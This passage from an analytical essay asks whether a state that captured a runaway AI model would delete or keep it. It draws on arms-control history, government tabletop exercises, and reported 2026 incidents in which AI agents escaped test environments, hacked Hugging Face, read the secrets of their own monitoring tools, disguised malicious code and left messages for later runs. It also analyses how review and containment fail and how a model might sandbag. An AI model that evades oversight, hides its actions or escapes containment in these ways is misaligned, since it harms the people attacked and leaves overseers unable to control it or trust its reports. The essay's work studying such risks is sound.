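A state can also benefit from something dangerous without taking it over. Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian hacker, ran GameOver Zeus, a network of up to a million infected computers that criminals used to steal more than $100 million, mostly from bank accounts. The United States charged him in 2014 and later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest. He was reportedly living openly on Russia's Black Sea coast.

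Russian law forbids extraditing Russian citizens, which explains why he never reached an American court, but not why Russia left him free. In 2015 researchers at the Dutch security company Fox-IT reported that someone had been searching the infected machines for information unrelated to bank theft, including secret documents in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine. American officials and security researchers came to believe that Russian intelligence was using his network to spy. Russia has not confirmed this, and the public evidence does not show whether he cooperated willingly.

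If the reports are right, Russia got access to computers in several countries without building the network or being held responsible for it. B could shelter a rogue AI system in much the same way, by failing to find the right accounts or finding a legal obstacle to closing them, while its intelligence service collected whatever the system brought in. But Russia could arrest Bogachev whenever it chose, whereas B might wait until it could no longer stop the system.

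### States that did disarm

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and given all of them up. It had finished six bombs and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered engineers to dismantle them, and they had finished by the time the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He did not tell the public about the weapons program until March 1993.

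De Klerk's reasons for giving up South Africa's nuclear weapons were mostly strategic. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was disappearing, and the bombs were an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Many observers also suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Moral concerns may have played a part, but they had not stopped earlier governments from building the bombs.

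South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before disclosing them, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had to verify the disarmament afterward. They used years of operating records to estimate how much enriched uranium the plant should have produced, compared this with what remained, and found nothing to suggest that any was missing. But South Africa kept much of the uranium, which is the hardest ingredient of a weapon to make. It holds the material under international monitoring and has resisted American requests to give it up.

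States gave up weapons on a larger scale under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of them Russian and American, and destroyed them under OPCW inspection. The United States finished last, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than a decade after its final deadline. It was late largely because old munitions were hard to destroy without poisoning people nearby. It completed the work even though relations with Russia were then the worst in decades.

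In 2018, a few months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain attributed the attack to Russia. A government can destroy 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and keep the ability to make a few grams, which it may find more useful.

### Famous violations are a selected sample

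In five of these cases, a government kept or used something it might have renounced, and in two, a government gave something up. We can't infer from that ratio how often states comply, because dramatic cases are written about more often. Writers return to Operation Paperclip every few years because its story includes rocket engineers and a moon landing. Most of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had no chemical weapons when they joined and have had none since, but few people want to read about that. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all let the Soviet nuclear warheads on their soil go to Russia in the 1990s.

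A bias in the other direction is harder to correct, because historians can study only the violations that somebody discovered, and nobody knows how many programmes remain secret. Without a defector, Biopreparat might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Most of the compliant majority is also the wrong comparison for B's decision. A country that has never had nerve gas gives up only the option of having it, whereas B must destroy a working model already on its territory. Fewer governments have faced that choice, and they have responded in very different ways. The circumstances in which they chose are more informative than how many chose each way.

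### How a captured model compares

| What the state could keep | Rivalry at the time | How easy to hide | Military value to the holder | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German specialists, 1946 | High and rising | People hard to hide, their pasts easy | High | None |
| Unit 731 data, 1947 | High and rising | Easy | Uncertain, but officials expected a lot | None |
| Soviet germ weapons, after 1972 | High | Fairly easy, behind civilian work | High in Soviet eyes | None until 1991 |
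| Syrian chemical remnant, after 2013 | Civil war | Easy in small amounts | High | Yes, but reliant on Syria's declaration |
| Bogachev's network | High | Easy to deny | Moderate, and almost free | None |
| South African bombs, 1990 | Falling quickly | Fairly easy | Low by then | After the fact |
| Declared chemical stockpiles, 1997–2023 | Low, then high | Hard in bulk | Low | Continuous |

Military value seems to explain whether states give up a weapon better than rivalry does. Nixon gave up germ weapons at the height of the Cold War because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, and the United States kept destroying its nerve agent while Russia was at war in Ukraine. The decision depends on how valuable officials believe the weapon is, since the Soviet Union also considered germ weapons and reached the opposite conclusion. A captured model would have high military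 value for any state that is well behind in AI and has the chips to run it. Unlike nerve gas, it would also be useful outside the armed forces. A finance ministry, for example, might want it to write software around the clock.

The model would be easier to hide than anything in the table, since B needs only a drive to store it. Running it on many chips would attract more attention, but B could claim the chips were doing ordinary computing, as Biopreparat claimed its fermenters were for making vaccines.

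Rivalry depends on B's relationship with A. If they are allies, B has less to fear from A's copy of the system and more to lose from a quarrel, so it might be glad to let A deal with the problem. If they are enemies, B will distrust A's request, much as Soviet officials distrusted Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

Of these capabilities, a captured model is the hardest to verify by inspection. No body has the right to search B's data centres for captured models. Inspectors in South Africa could check the uranium against the limited amount a plant can produce, but a file can be copied any number of times, so there is no expected total to check against. Even full records of what B's chips had run would not reveal a copy that B never runs.

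The time needed to catch B makes this worse for A. Three and a half years passed between Syria's joining the convention and the attack on Khan Shaykhun, even though Syria was under inspection throughout. At the pace METR measured, a captured model would be far behind the best ones within a year. If A took as long to catch B as the world took to catch Syria, B would already have gained most of the advantage it was going to get.

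## How governments have responded to dangerous AI so far

No government is known to have decided whether to delete another country's runaway model, but since 2025 researchers have put serving and former officials through simulations of similar AI crises and recorded what they asked for. In 2026 the US government also had to decide what to do with real models it considered dangerous.

### A simulated attack by rogue agents

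The closest rehearsal is RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, players acted as the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response.

At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

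In all four runs, the players then wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In a separate paper, Vermeer, who helped write up the exercise, judged those weapons unlikely to be reliable. Every group also called cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel to Beijing ready in advance, similar to the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026.

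This is good evidence for sceptics who think governments would feel little temptation to capture a rogue system. In the first turn, players said that if China was behind the attack, it was an act of war and the United States should move to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help.

But players also said it would be valuable to capture versions of the AI model and analyse them. Smith and colleagues list this idea under a capability to study AI systems quickly, which players wanted so that they could understand the threat, trace its origin and build countermeasures. These are forensic reasons for keeping a copy, and Smith and colleagues mention no player who wanted to put the model to work. They also don't report how many runs the idea came up in, although they do for many other proposals.

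Still, a government could use the model with the same chips and staff it needed to study the model. In every run, some players wanted a plan for developing AI cyberdefences quickly, and a captured model with expert hacking skills would be an obvious place to start. They also asked for ways to deter China and others from taking advantage of the crisis.

The players wanted a copy while the attack was still going on, when it could help them stop the agents. They never faced the harder decision of whether to give it up some months later, when the agents would be gone and the copy would still be in a government laboratory.

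### When the players' own side has the AI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND exercise, in which the AI has not yet hurt anyone. The players first hear that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

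The players' advice depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an edge wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

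*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a different difficulty, which arose in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. By acting against the developer, the ministers would be admitting that they had failed to govern the technology and turning against a strategic asset.

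The players also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they relied on the developer's account, which might be biased. Nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a national crisis, so the players spent time debating that instead of responding. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download its weights, so the government lost the leverage it had in the first turn.

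FlowGPT was a case of criminal misuse, and its developer never lost it to a rogue system. The exercise is more useful as a guide to what might happen after B captures a model. Ministers who had approved the capture and paid for the laboratory would be embarrassed to end the project, and would depend on the laboratory to tell them whether it was safe. If an equally capable model then became available to download, they could argue that deleting theirs would achieve nothing, though they would also have less reason to keep it.

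The imagined case of state B combines features of all three exercises.

| Case | Harm so far | What the AI offers the government | Who controls the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, second turn | Deaths and worldwide disruption | Information about the attack, if the government can capture a copy | Nobody |
| Two Moonshots | None | A possible lead over China | An American company |
| European exercises | Large-scale cybercrime | A national industry that the state has paid for | The developer, though criminals misuse it |
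| Runaway model in state B | Little that anyone can see | A capability that B may be unable to build | Nobody |

B's model is as uncontrolled as the agents in Robot Insurgency, but it has killed no one and offers B much more. B's officials might therefore argue much as the players in Two Moonshots did, with each person's position depending a good deal on what they already thought of A. If another copy caused a disaster elsewhere, the discussion could change quickly.

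### A shutdown that came too late

A separate exercise in Washington, based on the *AI 2027* scenario, included well-known AI experts and former government officials. When the AI conspicuously went rogue, the players shut it down internationally and unplugged the servers, as the sceptics would expect, but they still lost. One player later recalled that the shutdown had taken a few months, and that by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the group largely agreed that the system could probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

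That was the players' judgement, and the game stopped before anyone could test it. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have competed with the rogue one. An official in B who wanted to keep a copy to hunt for the others could cite this game as support. An opponent could reply that the players lost because a few copies survived, and that B is proposing to preserve one on purpose.

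### What the exercises leave out

Only 17 of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency were current or former US officials. Eleven of those officials were the only players in the fourth run, while analysts from RAND and elsewhere made up most of the other three groups. RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI and for others who had shown an interest in it, so the players had probably thought more about losing control of AI than a typical minister has. The designers had also chosen to emphasise that risk. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that the centre has run hundreds of simulations, so the 13 runs of these three scenarios are a small share of the total.

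Restraint is also easy in role-play, because a player who recommends destroying the system gives up nothing and faces no pressure from an intelligence agency to keep a copy. Most of the players were American and the rest apparently European, so the exercises are a poor guide to what officials in China, Russia or a country under sanctions would do.

The choice of scenario also matters. On 21 July 2026, the same month that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of two committees of the House of Representatives. CSIS's account, *Red Kraken*, opens with the Hugging Face attack, but the opponent in the exercise was China, played by an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The politicians had to defend American ports, railways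 and software during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027.

The choice suggests that news of an AI getting out of its developer's control can quickly become part of an argument about a rival. It is not a surprising choice, though, because one of the two committees exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and CSIS may well have planned the game before the attack. In B's cabinet, an argument about a rival would help the official who wants to keep the model.

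### The Pentagon's quarrel and the NSA's new tool

Governments' actions toward real AI systems are better evidence than officials' statements in a game. Much of the public record from 2026 concerns Anthropic's Mythos models. In April Anthropic limited the first of them, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release.

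Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its Claude model for "all lawful purposes". The company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon moved to cut the company off, and it later labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview. Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating to use it in other departments. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

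In April it was unclear what the NSA was doing with Mythos, while most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The newspaper's sources expected the model to help the NSA get into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were assisting in live operations. The reported reason was that America needed an early lead because its adversaries would surely use such models, an argument an official in B could also make about A.

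Axios also reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, did not have Mythos in April. Budget politics or turmoil inside the agency may explain the delay, but the spies still had the model before the civilian defenders did. If B's government worked in a similar way, a model it seized for defensive research could go first to the people best able to attack with it.

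The White House also rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials were concerned about security, and some thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors.

### Taking Mythos offline

The June export-control directive that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline looks at first like evidence of restraint, because it showed that a government could quickly take a powerful AI system away from some of its own intelligence analysts, who valued it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the NSA told some analysts on a Friday that they would lose the model.

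However, the directive restricted exports, and the administration had not asked anyone to delete the models. The suspension was also short, and the NSA may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements. A government trying to keep a capability out of foreign hands would act much like one that feared the capability itself, so the directive is weak evidence that Washington would destroy a dangerous model.

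The same month, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told a journalist that Warner had misunderstood, and that authorised testers had been using Mythos to check internal networks. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) likewise describes a controlled test. Mythos was therefore less like a rogue system than Warner's account suggested, but officials had still watched it find flaws in some of their best-protected systems, which gave them reason both to fear it and to want it.

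A June executive order then told the NSA to use classified tests to measure how good AI models are at hacking. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers cannot opt out of this assessment and may never learn the result, though most of the system the order created is voluntary. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all the models. Testing is a legitimate reason to want access, but the NSA now judges how dangerous a model is while also having a use for the most dangerous ones, much as the agency behind Operation Paperclip both vetted the German scientists and recruited them.

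*Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* ("The US military thought it had got rid of Anthropic"; Antipov, 2026), published in August on a Russian security news site, reported that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. The report needs caution because it is Russian trade-press coverage of American spies. Even if it is wrong, a minister in another government who had read it would be slow to believe that A wanted a runaway model deleted purely for everyone's safety.

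None of these models had escaped. Anthropic still controlled them and could withdraw them, as it did in June, and its engineers were helping the NSA to use them. The closest case was Mythos 5, which used fake identities to submit malicious code to the software-sharing site GitHub during a British government evaluation in July, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Washington's conduct therefore shows that it wants dangerous capabilities that somebody controls, but not that the NSA would accept a model that had already escaped from its owner.

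### Why the temptation may be weak

Sceptics can argue that rulers dislike anything powerful that they don't control. Authoritarian governments especially work hard to stop any army, party or company on their territory from acting independently, and they would not tolerate a system that earns its own money, breaks into networks and obeys nobody. Democracies have a milder form of this worry. Some Pentagon officials said Anthropic's refusal proved that the military could not count on the company when it was needed, and a runaway model would be much less dependable than a company with contracts and a chief executive.

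This fear is a strong argument against sheltering a system but a weaker one against seizing it, because officials may expect seizure to bring the system under control. A ruler who fears a model loose in a data centre may accept it in a guarded building if the guards seem competent. Fear leads officials to delete the model only if they also doubt that they can contain it.

A state with leading AI companies also has less need to capture a dangerous system. The NSA obtained Mythos with the developer's help, which is much better than holding a hostile copy without support. The temptation to capture one should therefore be weakest in the United States and perhaps China, and stronger in countries that depend on foreign models and have seen Washington cut off access to them. However, most of the evidence about how officials behave comes from the United States.

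### Beijing's warnings

Chinese official texts seem to support the sceptics. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), an opinion piece favouring a US-China agreement, notes that a 2024 report from a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee listed AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters as a potential risk. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

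People's Daily (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, published an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi, who said that a country might create the first superintelligence without international cooperation, but that making it safe for all of humanity would require cooperation. He called for an effective international body to coordinate AI governance and warned of incalculable harm if AI development became an arms race. China Daily reported in English his conclusion that it is better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush.

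If China's leaders believe this, they should want a runaway model deleted. But the warnings are easy to make, and parts of them suit China's interests. The interviewer complained that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor, and Zeng said that countries with advanced technology had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. A country that is behind benefits if the country ahead slows down. China would therefore have reason to publish the warnings whether or not its leaders were afraid, though the warnings may still be sincere.

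The evidence from China's conduct is mixed. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the AI security company Irregular, discusses hackers who used an advanced AI model to run most of an operation against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Irregular calls it the first publicly documented case of a state-backed campaign that relied on such a model as a core operator. Anthropic assessed that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, but they may not have needed approval from anyone who thinks about superintelligence.

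The hacking doesn't strictly contradict the warnings, because Zeng was talking about a future system that might escape human control, while the hackers were using a current model as a tool. American officials make the same distinction. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the NSA, warned that advanced AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. By then the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for attacks. Both governments seem able to fear AI in general while using whatever model they have.

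Warnings about losing control of AI apply to a model that has escaped, but once a state has captured the model, officials may see it as one more tool. Soviet officials passed off germ weapons work as vaccine research even after their government had signed a treaty banning such weapons. An official who wanted to keep a captured model could similarly say that it was no longer out of control.

The warnings might have more effect inside a government than on its rivals. A Chinese official who argued for deleting a captured model could quote the party's own journal, which is safer than appearing to side with the Americans. Such objections might only cause delay, as they did with Operation Paperclip. But even a few months' delay would erase much of an AI model's lead, so colleagues who wanted to keep the captured copy would have less reason to.

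## Whether a state could contain what it had captured

Officials in B who fear the runaway model may still vote to keep it if they think their laboratory can contain it. Besides locking the building, they would have to stop the system from copying its weights out and stop a bribed technician from carrying them out. They would also have to prevent the running system from affecting outside machines except through channels B has chosen, and make sure that the outputs sent through those channels don't harm B when people act on them.

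### Why a useful system is hard to contain

A model on a machine with no network link, in a room nobody enters, is about as safe as a file on a disk, but B gains nothing from it. To use the model, B has to let someone carry questions in and answers out, and then act on the answers. Every answer B acts on lets the system affect the world, no matter how well the machine is isolated.

The more valuable the work, the more B has to open and the harder the results usually are to check.

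| What B uses the model for | What B has to open | How B can check the results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, B only stores the file | Nothing | There are none |
| Mathematical proofs | A way to carry short texts out | A computer verifies each proof |
| Government software | A route for large amounts of code into working systems | Engineers read and test the code |
| Advice on dealing with A | Secret files going in, ministers' attention coming out | Often only by waiting to see what happens |
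| Breaking into foreign networks | A live internet connection | Logs, if the system can't alter them |

Checking quickly becomes impractical, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose B runs a hundred instances, each writing 1,000 lines of code an hour, day and night. That makes 2.4 million lines a day. If a careful engineer can review 300 lines an hour for eight hours, B needs a thousand reviewers to read everything. With 50 reviewers, it can read a twentieth of the code. If they spot half of the deliberate flaws they read, a single flaw has a 97.5% chance of getting through. If the system planted ten, there would still be a 78% chance that reviewers found none of them.

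Automatic tests and other AI models could do some of the reviewing, which would improve these odds. But B would be under pressure to review less, because approving code without reading it takes no effort and most of the code would work.

### Harm without an escape

A captured system that never escapes could still give false advice, hide a flaw in software it writes for a ministry, or deliberately do poor work when B asks for something the system is trying to avoid. These failures may be worse for B than an escape, because an escape leaves traces on other people's machines, while these are hard to tell from the honest mistakes AI models often make. If the system warns that A is hostile, B's analysts may never learn whether it was lying, mistaken or right.

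The nearest real example comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' models. Its position resembles B's more than a developer's does, because it runs systems it did not build. AISI's *Incident Report* covers the July evaluation in which Mythos 5 used fake identities to push malicious code. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used.

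AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that the test would reflect what a skilled human attacker could do. None of them broke out of the test environment or tried to. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. A human volunteer had refused the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

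AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real. B would have the same difficulty judging a captured model's behavior in B's laboratory.

### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the dangers the environment's controls addressed, including uncontrolled traffic to the outside and activity that staff could not trace. The agents needed to install software for some tasks, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store instead of the open internet. The company wrote that its controls "balanced security and utility", which B's controls would also have to do.

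In May some agents began leaving notes for one another in the store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the store offline, made repairs and let testing resume on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to reach the internet.

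They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into it between 11 and 13 July. Using AI tools that sort security alerts, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

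OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July. Investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, warned the company, and learned on 20 July that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident, twelve days after the agents had reached the internet. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. If B secretly held a model, it could not exchange information this way without revealing what it had.

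The clean-up also took time. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work on that family of models and locked away the weights, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. During the incident, agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the tool that monitored for intruders. A state that captures such a system therefore has to protect its monitoring tools from the system as well as prevent it from escaping.

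### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic discovered its incidents later still. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which staff found only in August. Their first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. They then searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

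Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a milder set of cases, in which Claude acted on real websites, some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House.

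One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it on 18 July while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Anthropic told the Philadelphia police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and nobody had asked it to hack anything, so a captor could run into this kind of trouble with an ordinary office task.

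### What the developers knew and B would not

These companies had built the models and the environments that failed. OpenAI could search its training records, where it found that some models had been rewarded after getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Anthropic could use Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts. Both could bring in outside evaluators such as METR.

B would have a file and some logs from a data centre. It would not know what the training had rewarded, which odd habits the developer had already seen, or how the model normally behaved. If B used the captured model to check that model's own work, it would be relying on the system it distrusted. Using a different model would partly avoid this problem. Hugging Face did this when commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the material looked malicious. Its staff ran an openly published model on their own machines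 and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. B could do the same, though the open model would probably be less capable than the captured one.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI models can do. If that is true for the companies that develop the models, it is even more true for a government that captured one a month ago.

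### Leaks from secure institutions

B's ministers might trust a military laboratory or an intelligence service more than a software company. But such institutions have also lost control of dangerous things, and sometimes no one outside knew for a long time.

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat defector, said that a worker had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it. Local doctors identified anthrax within days, but the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took the hospital records, but two pathologists kept tissue samples. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the victims and found that they had lived or worked downwind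 of the laboratory.

The laboratory's secrecy made the accident worse, because doctors who have to guess at the source of an outbreak lose time. A secret AI laboratory would be just as reluctant to warn the owners of the machines its system had reached.

Laboratory infections with SARS, a respiratory disease, occurred without a weapons programme or a cover-up. The global outbreak ended in July 2003. Within weeks, a student in Singapore caught the virus from samples of a different virus that the laboratory had contaminated with SARS. In December, a military researcher in Taiwan infected himself while cleaning up a spill in a laboratory of the highest safety class. Doctors identified both cases within about two weeks, and neither man infected anyone else.

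The third leak, from China's national virology institute in Beijing, spread further. A student there fell ill on 25 March 2004 and took the train home to Anhui province and back, and the authorities did not announce the outbreak until 22 April. Nine people caught the disease, and the student's mother died. Investigators blamed a batch of virus that researchers had treated to make it harmless. The treatment had not worked, but the researchers then handled the batch with fewer precautions. B could make the same mistake by retraining the captured model to obey, testing it, and moving it to a less secure building without realising that the retraining had failed.

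The NSA, whose work depends on secrecy, lost some of its hacking tools. A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016, and the first files appeared to be about three years old. In April 2017 the group released the EternalBlue exploit. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

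| Incident | Known harm | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 deaths | Days for local doctors, 13 years for an official admission |
| SARS in Singapore and Taiwan, 2003 | Two infections, no deaths | About two weeks each |
| SARS in Beijing, 2004 | Nine infections, one death | Four weeks |
| NSA tools, published 2016–2017 | Over 200,000 computers infected by WannaCry | Perhaps three years before the first publication |
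| Claude break-in, January 2026 | Access to one organisation's systems | About seven months |
| AISI evaluation, July 2026 | None found | Three days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stolen passwords, code and some internal data | Twelve days from internet access to the link with OpenAI |

Only the AI incidents in the table involved something that was trying to get out. As with secret weapons programmes, the undiscovered cases are missing, so the times are probably shorter than B should expect.

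### The captor's best reply

An official who wanted to keep the model could answer that these failures had ordinary causes that B can avoid. OpenAI ran its tests with some safeguards off and asked the models to hack. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, which could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that critics found the failures unsurprising because people had chosen to switch off some safeguards. Leah Siskind, a former US government AI official, wrote in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) that each step came from a "reviewable and preventable" human decision.

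B could start by not connecting the system to the internet. No model in these incidents crossed an air gap, a complete physical separation from other networks. Even a software barrier can hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of evaluations run inside the company's own containment software. The review found that some models had exploited configuration errors, but none had broken through the software to reach forbidden outside systems.

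B could also give the system one narrow task and only a few chips. A single instance in the earlier example would write 24,000 lines a day, which ten engineers could read in full. A system no cleverer than its guards would also struggle to fool them for long. Most secure laboratories have no leaks in most years, and neither of the two official smallpox stores has had a known escape in four decades.

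This is a good argument for keeping a copy in storage, and a fair one for a short study on isolated machines. It is much weaker for a model that B means to use. Most of the human decisions Siskind describes had a purpose. OpenAI provided the software store because agents needed software, and AISI allowed internet access because it wanted realistic results. Officials in B would have similar reasons to make exceptions, and each exception would look small.

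Stricter controls are possible, but they limit or slow the work. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI (2026) said that its new restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity". Those companies could slow down because they had other models to sell. A government that had risked a confrontation with A to get one model would find it harder to leave that model idle.

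An air gap also depends on what people carry across it. The Stuxnet malware probably reached Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on a USB drive. B would need to move answers out of its laboratory every day, relying on tired people to follow the rules each time.

### How the answer changes with the system's ability

If the captured system is clearly less able than its guards, B can probably contain it. Engineers can follow what it writes, and its attempts at deception will tend to be clumsy. But B could probably download an equally able system, so it would have little reason to capture this one.

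It is harder to judge whether B could contain the leading models of 2026, which match or beat most experts at breaking into computers but remain unreliable at other things. B could probably hold one for a few months of study if it used an air gap, ran the model on only a few chips and gave it tasks with checkable answers. If the model had a network connection, B should expect containment failures, since several of the best-informed organisations in the world had them within the same year.

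If the system were far more capable than its guards, B might still be able to keep the weights inside the facility, but the guards could no longer judge the system's outputs, and it might persuade them to release it. B could then safely use only results that a simple computer program can verify, such as proofs. B would have to give up advice, strategy and most software, which are what a government would want from such a system.

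How hard a captured model is to contain depends on its motives as well as its abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and skill at evading monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. Across 400 simulated cases, the product had a correlation of 0.84 with how often each model completed a harmful aim without the monitor noticing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini failed more often. B could run similar tests and might find that its copy was safer than its abilities suggested. However, a model that hid its motives or skills would also score low, and because the scores are multiplied, one false low score would reduce the overall result.

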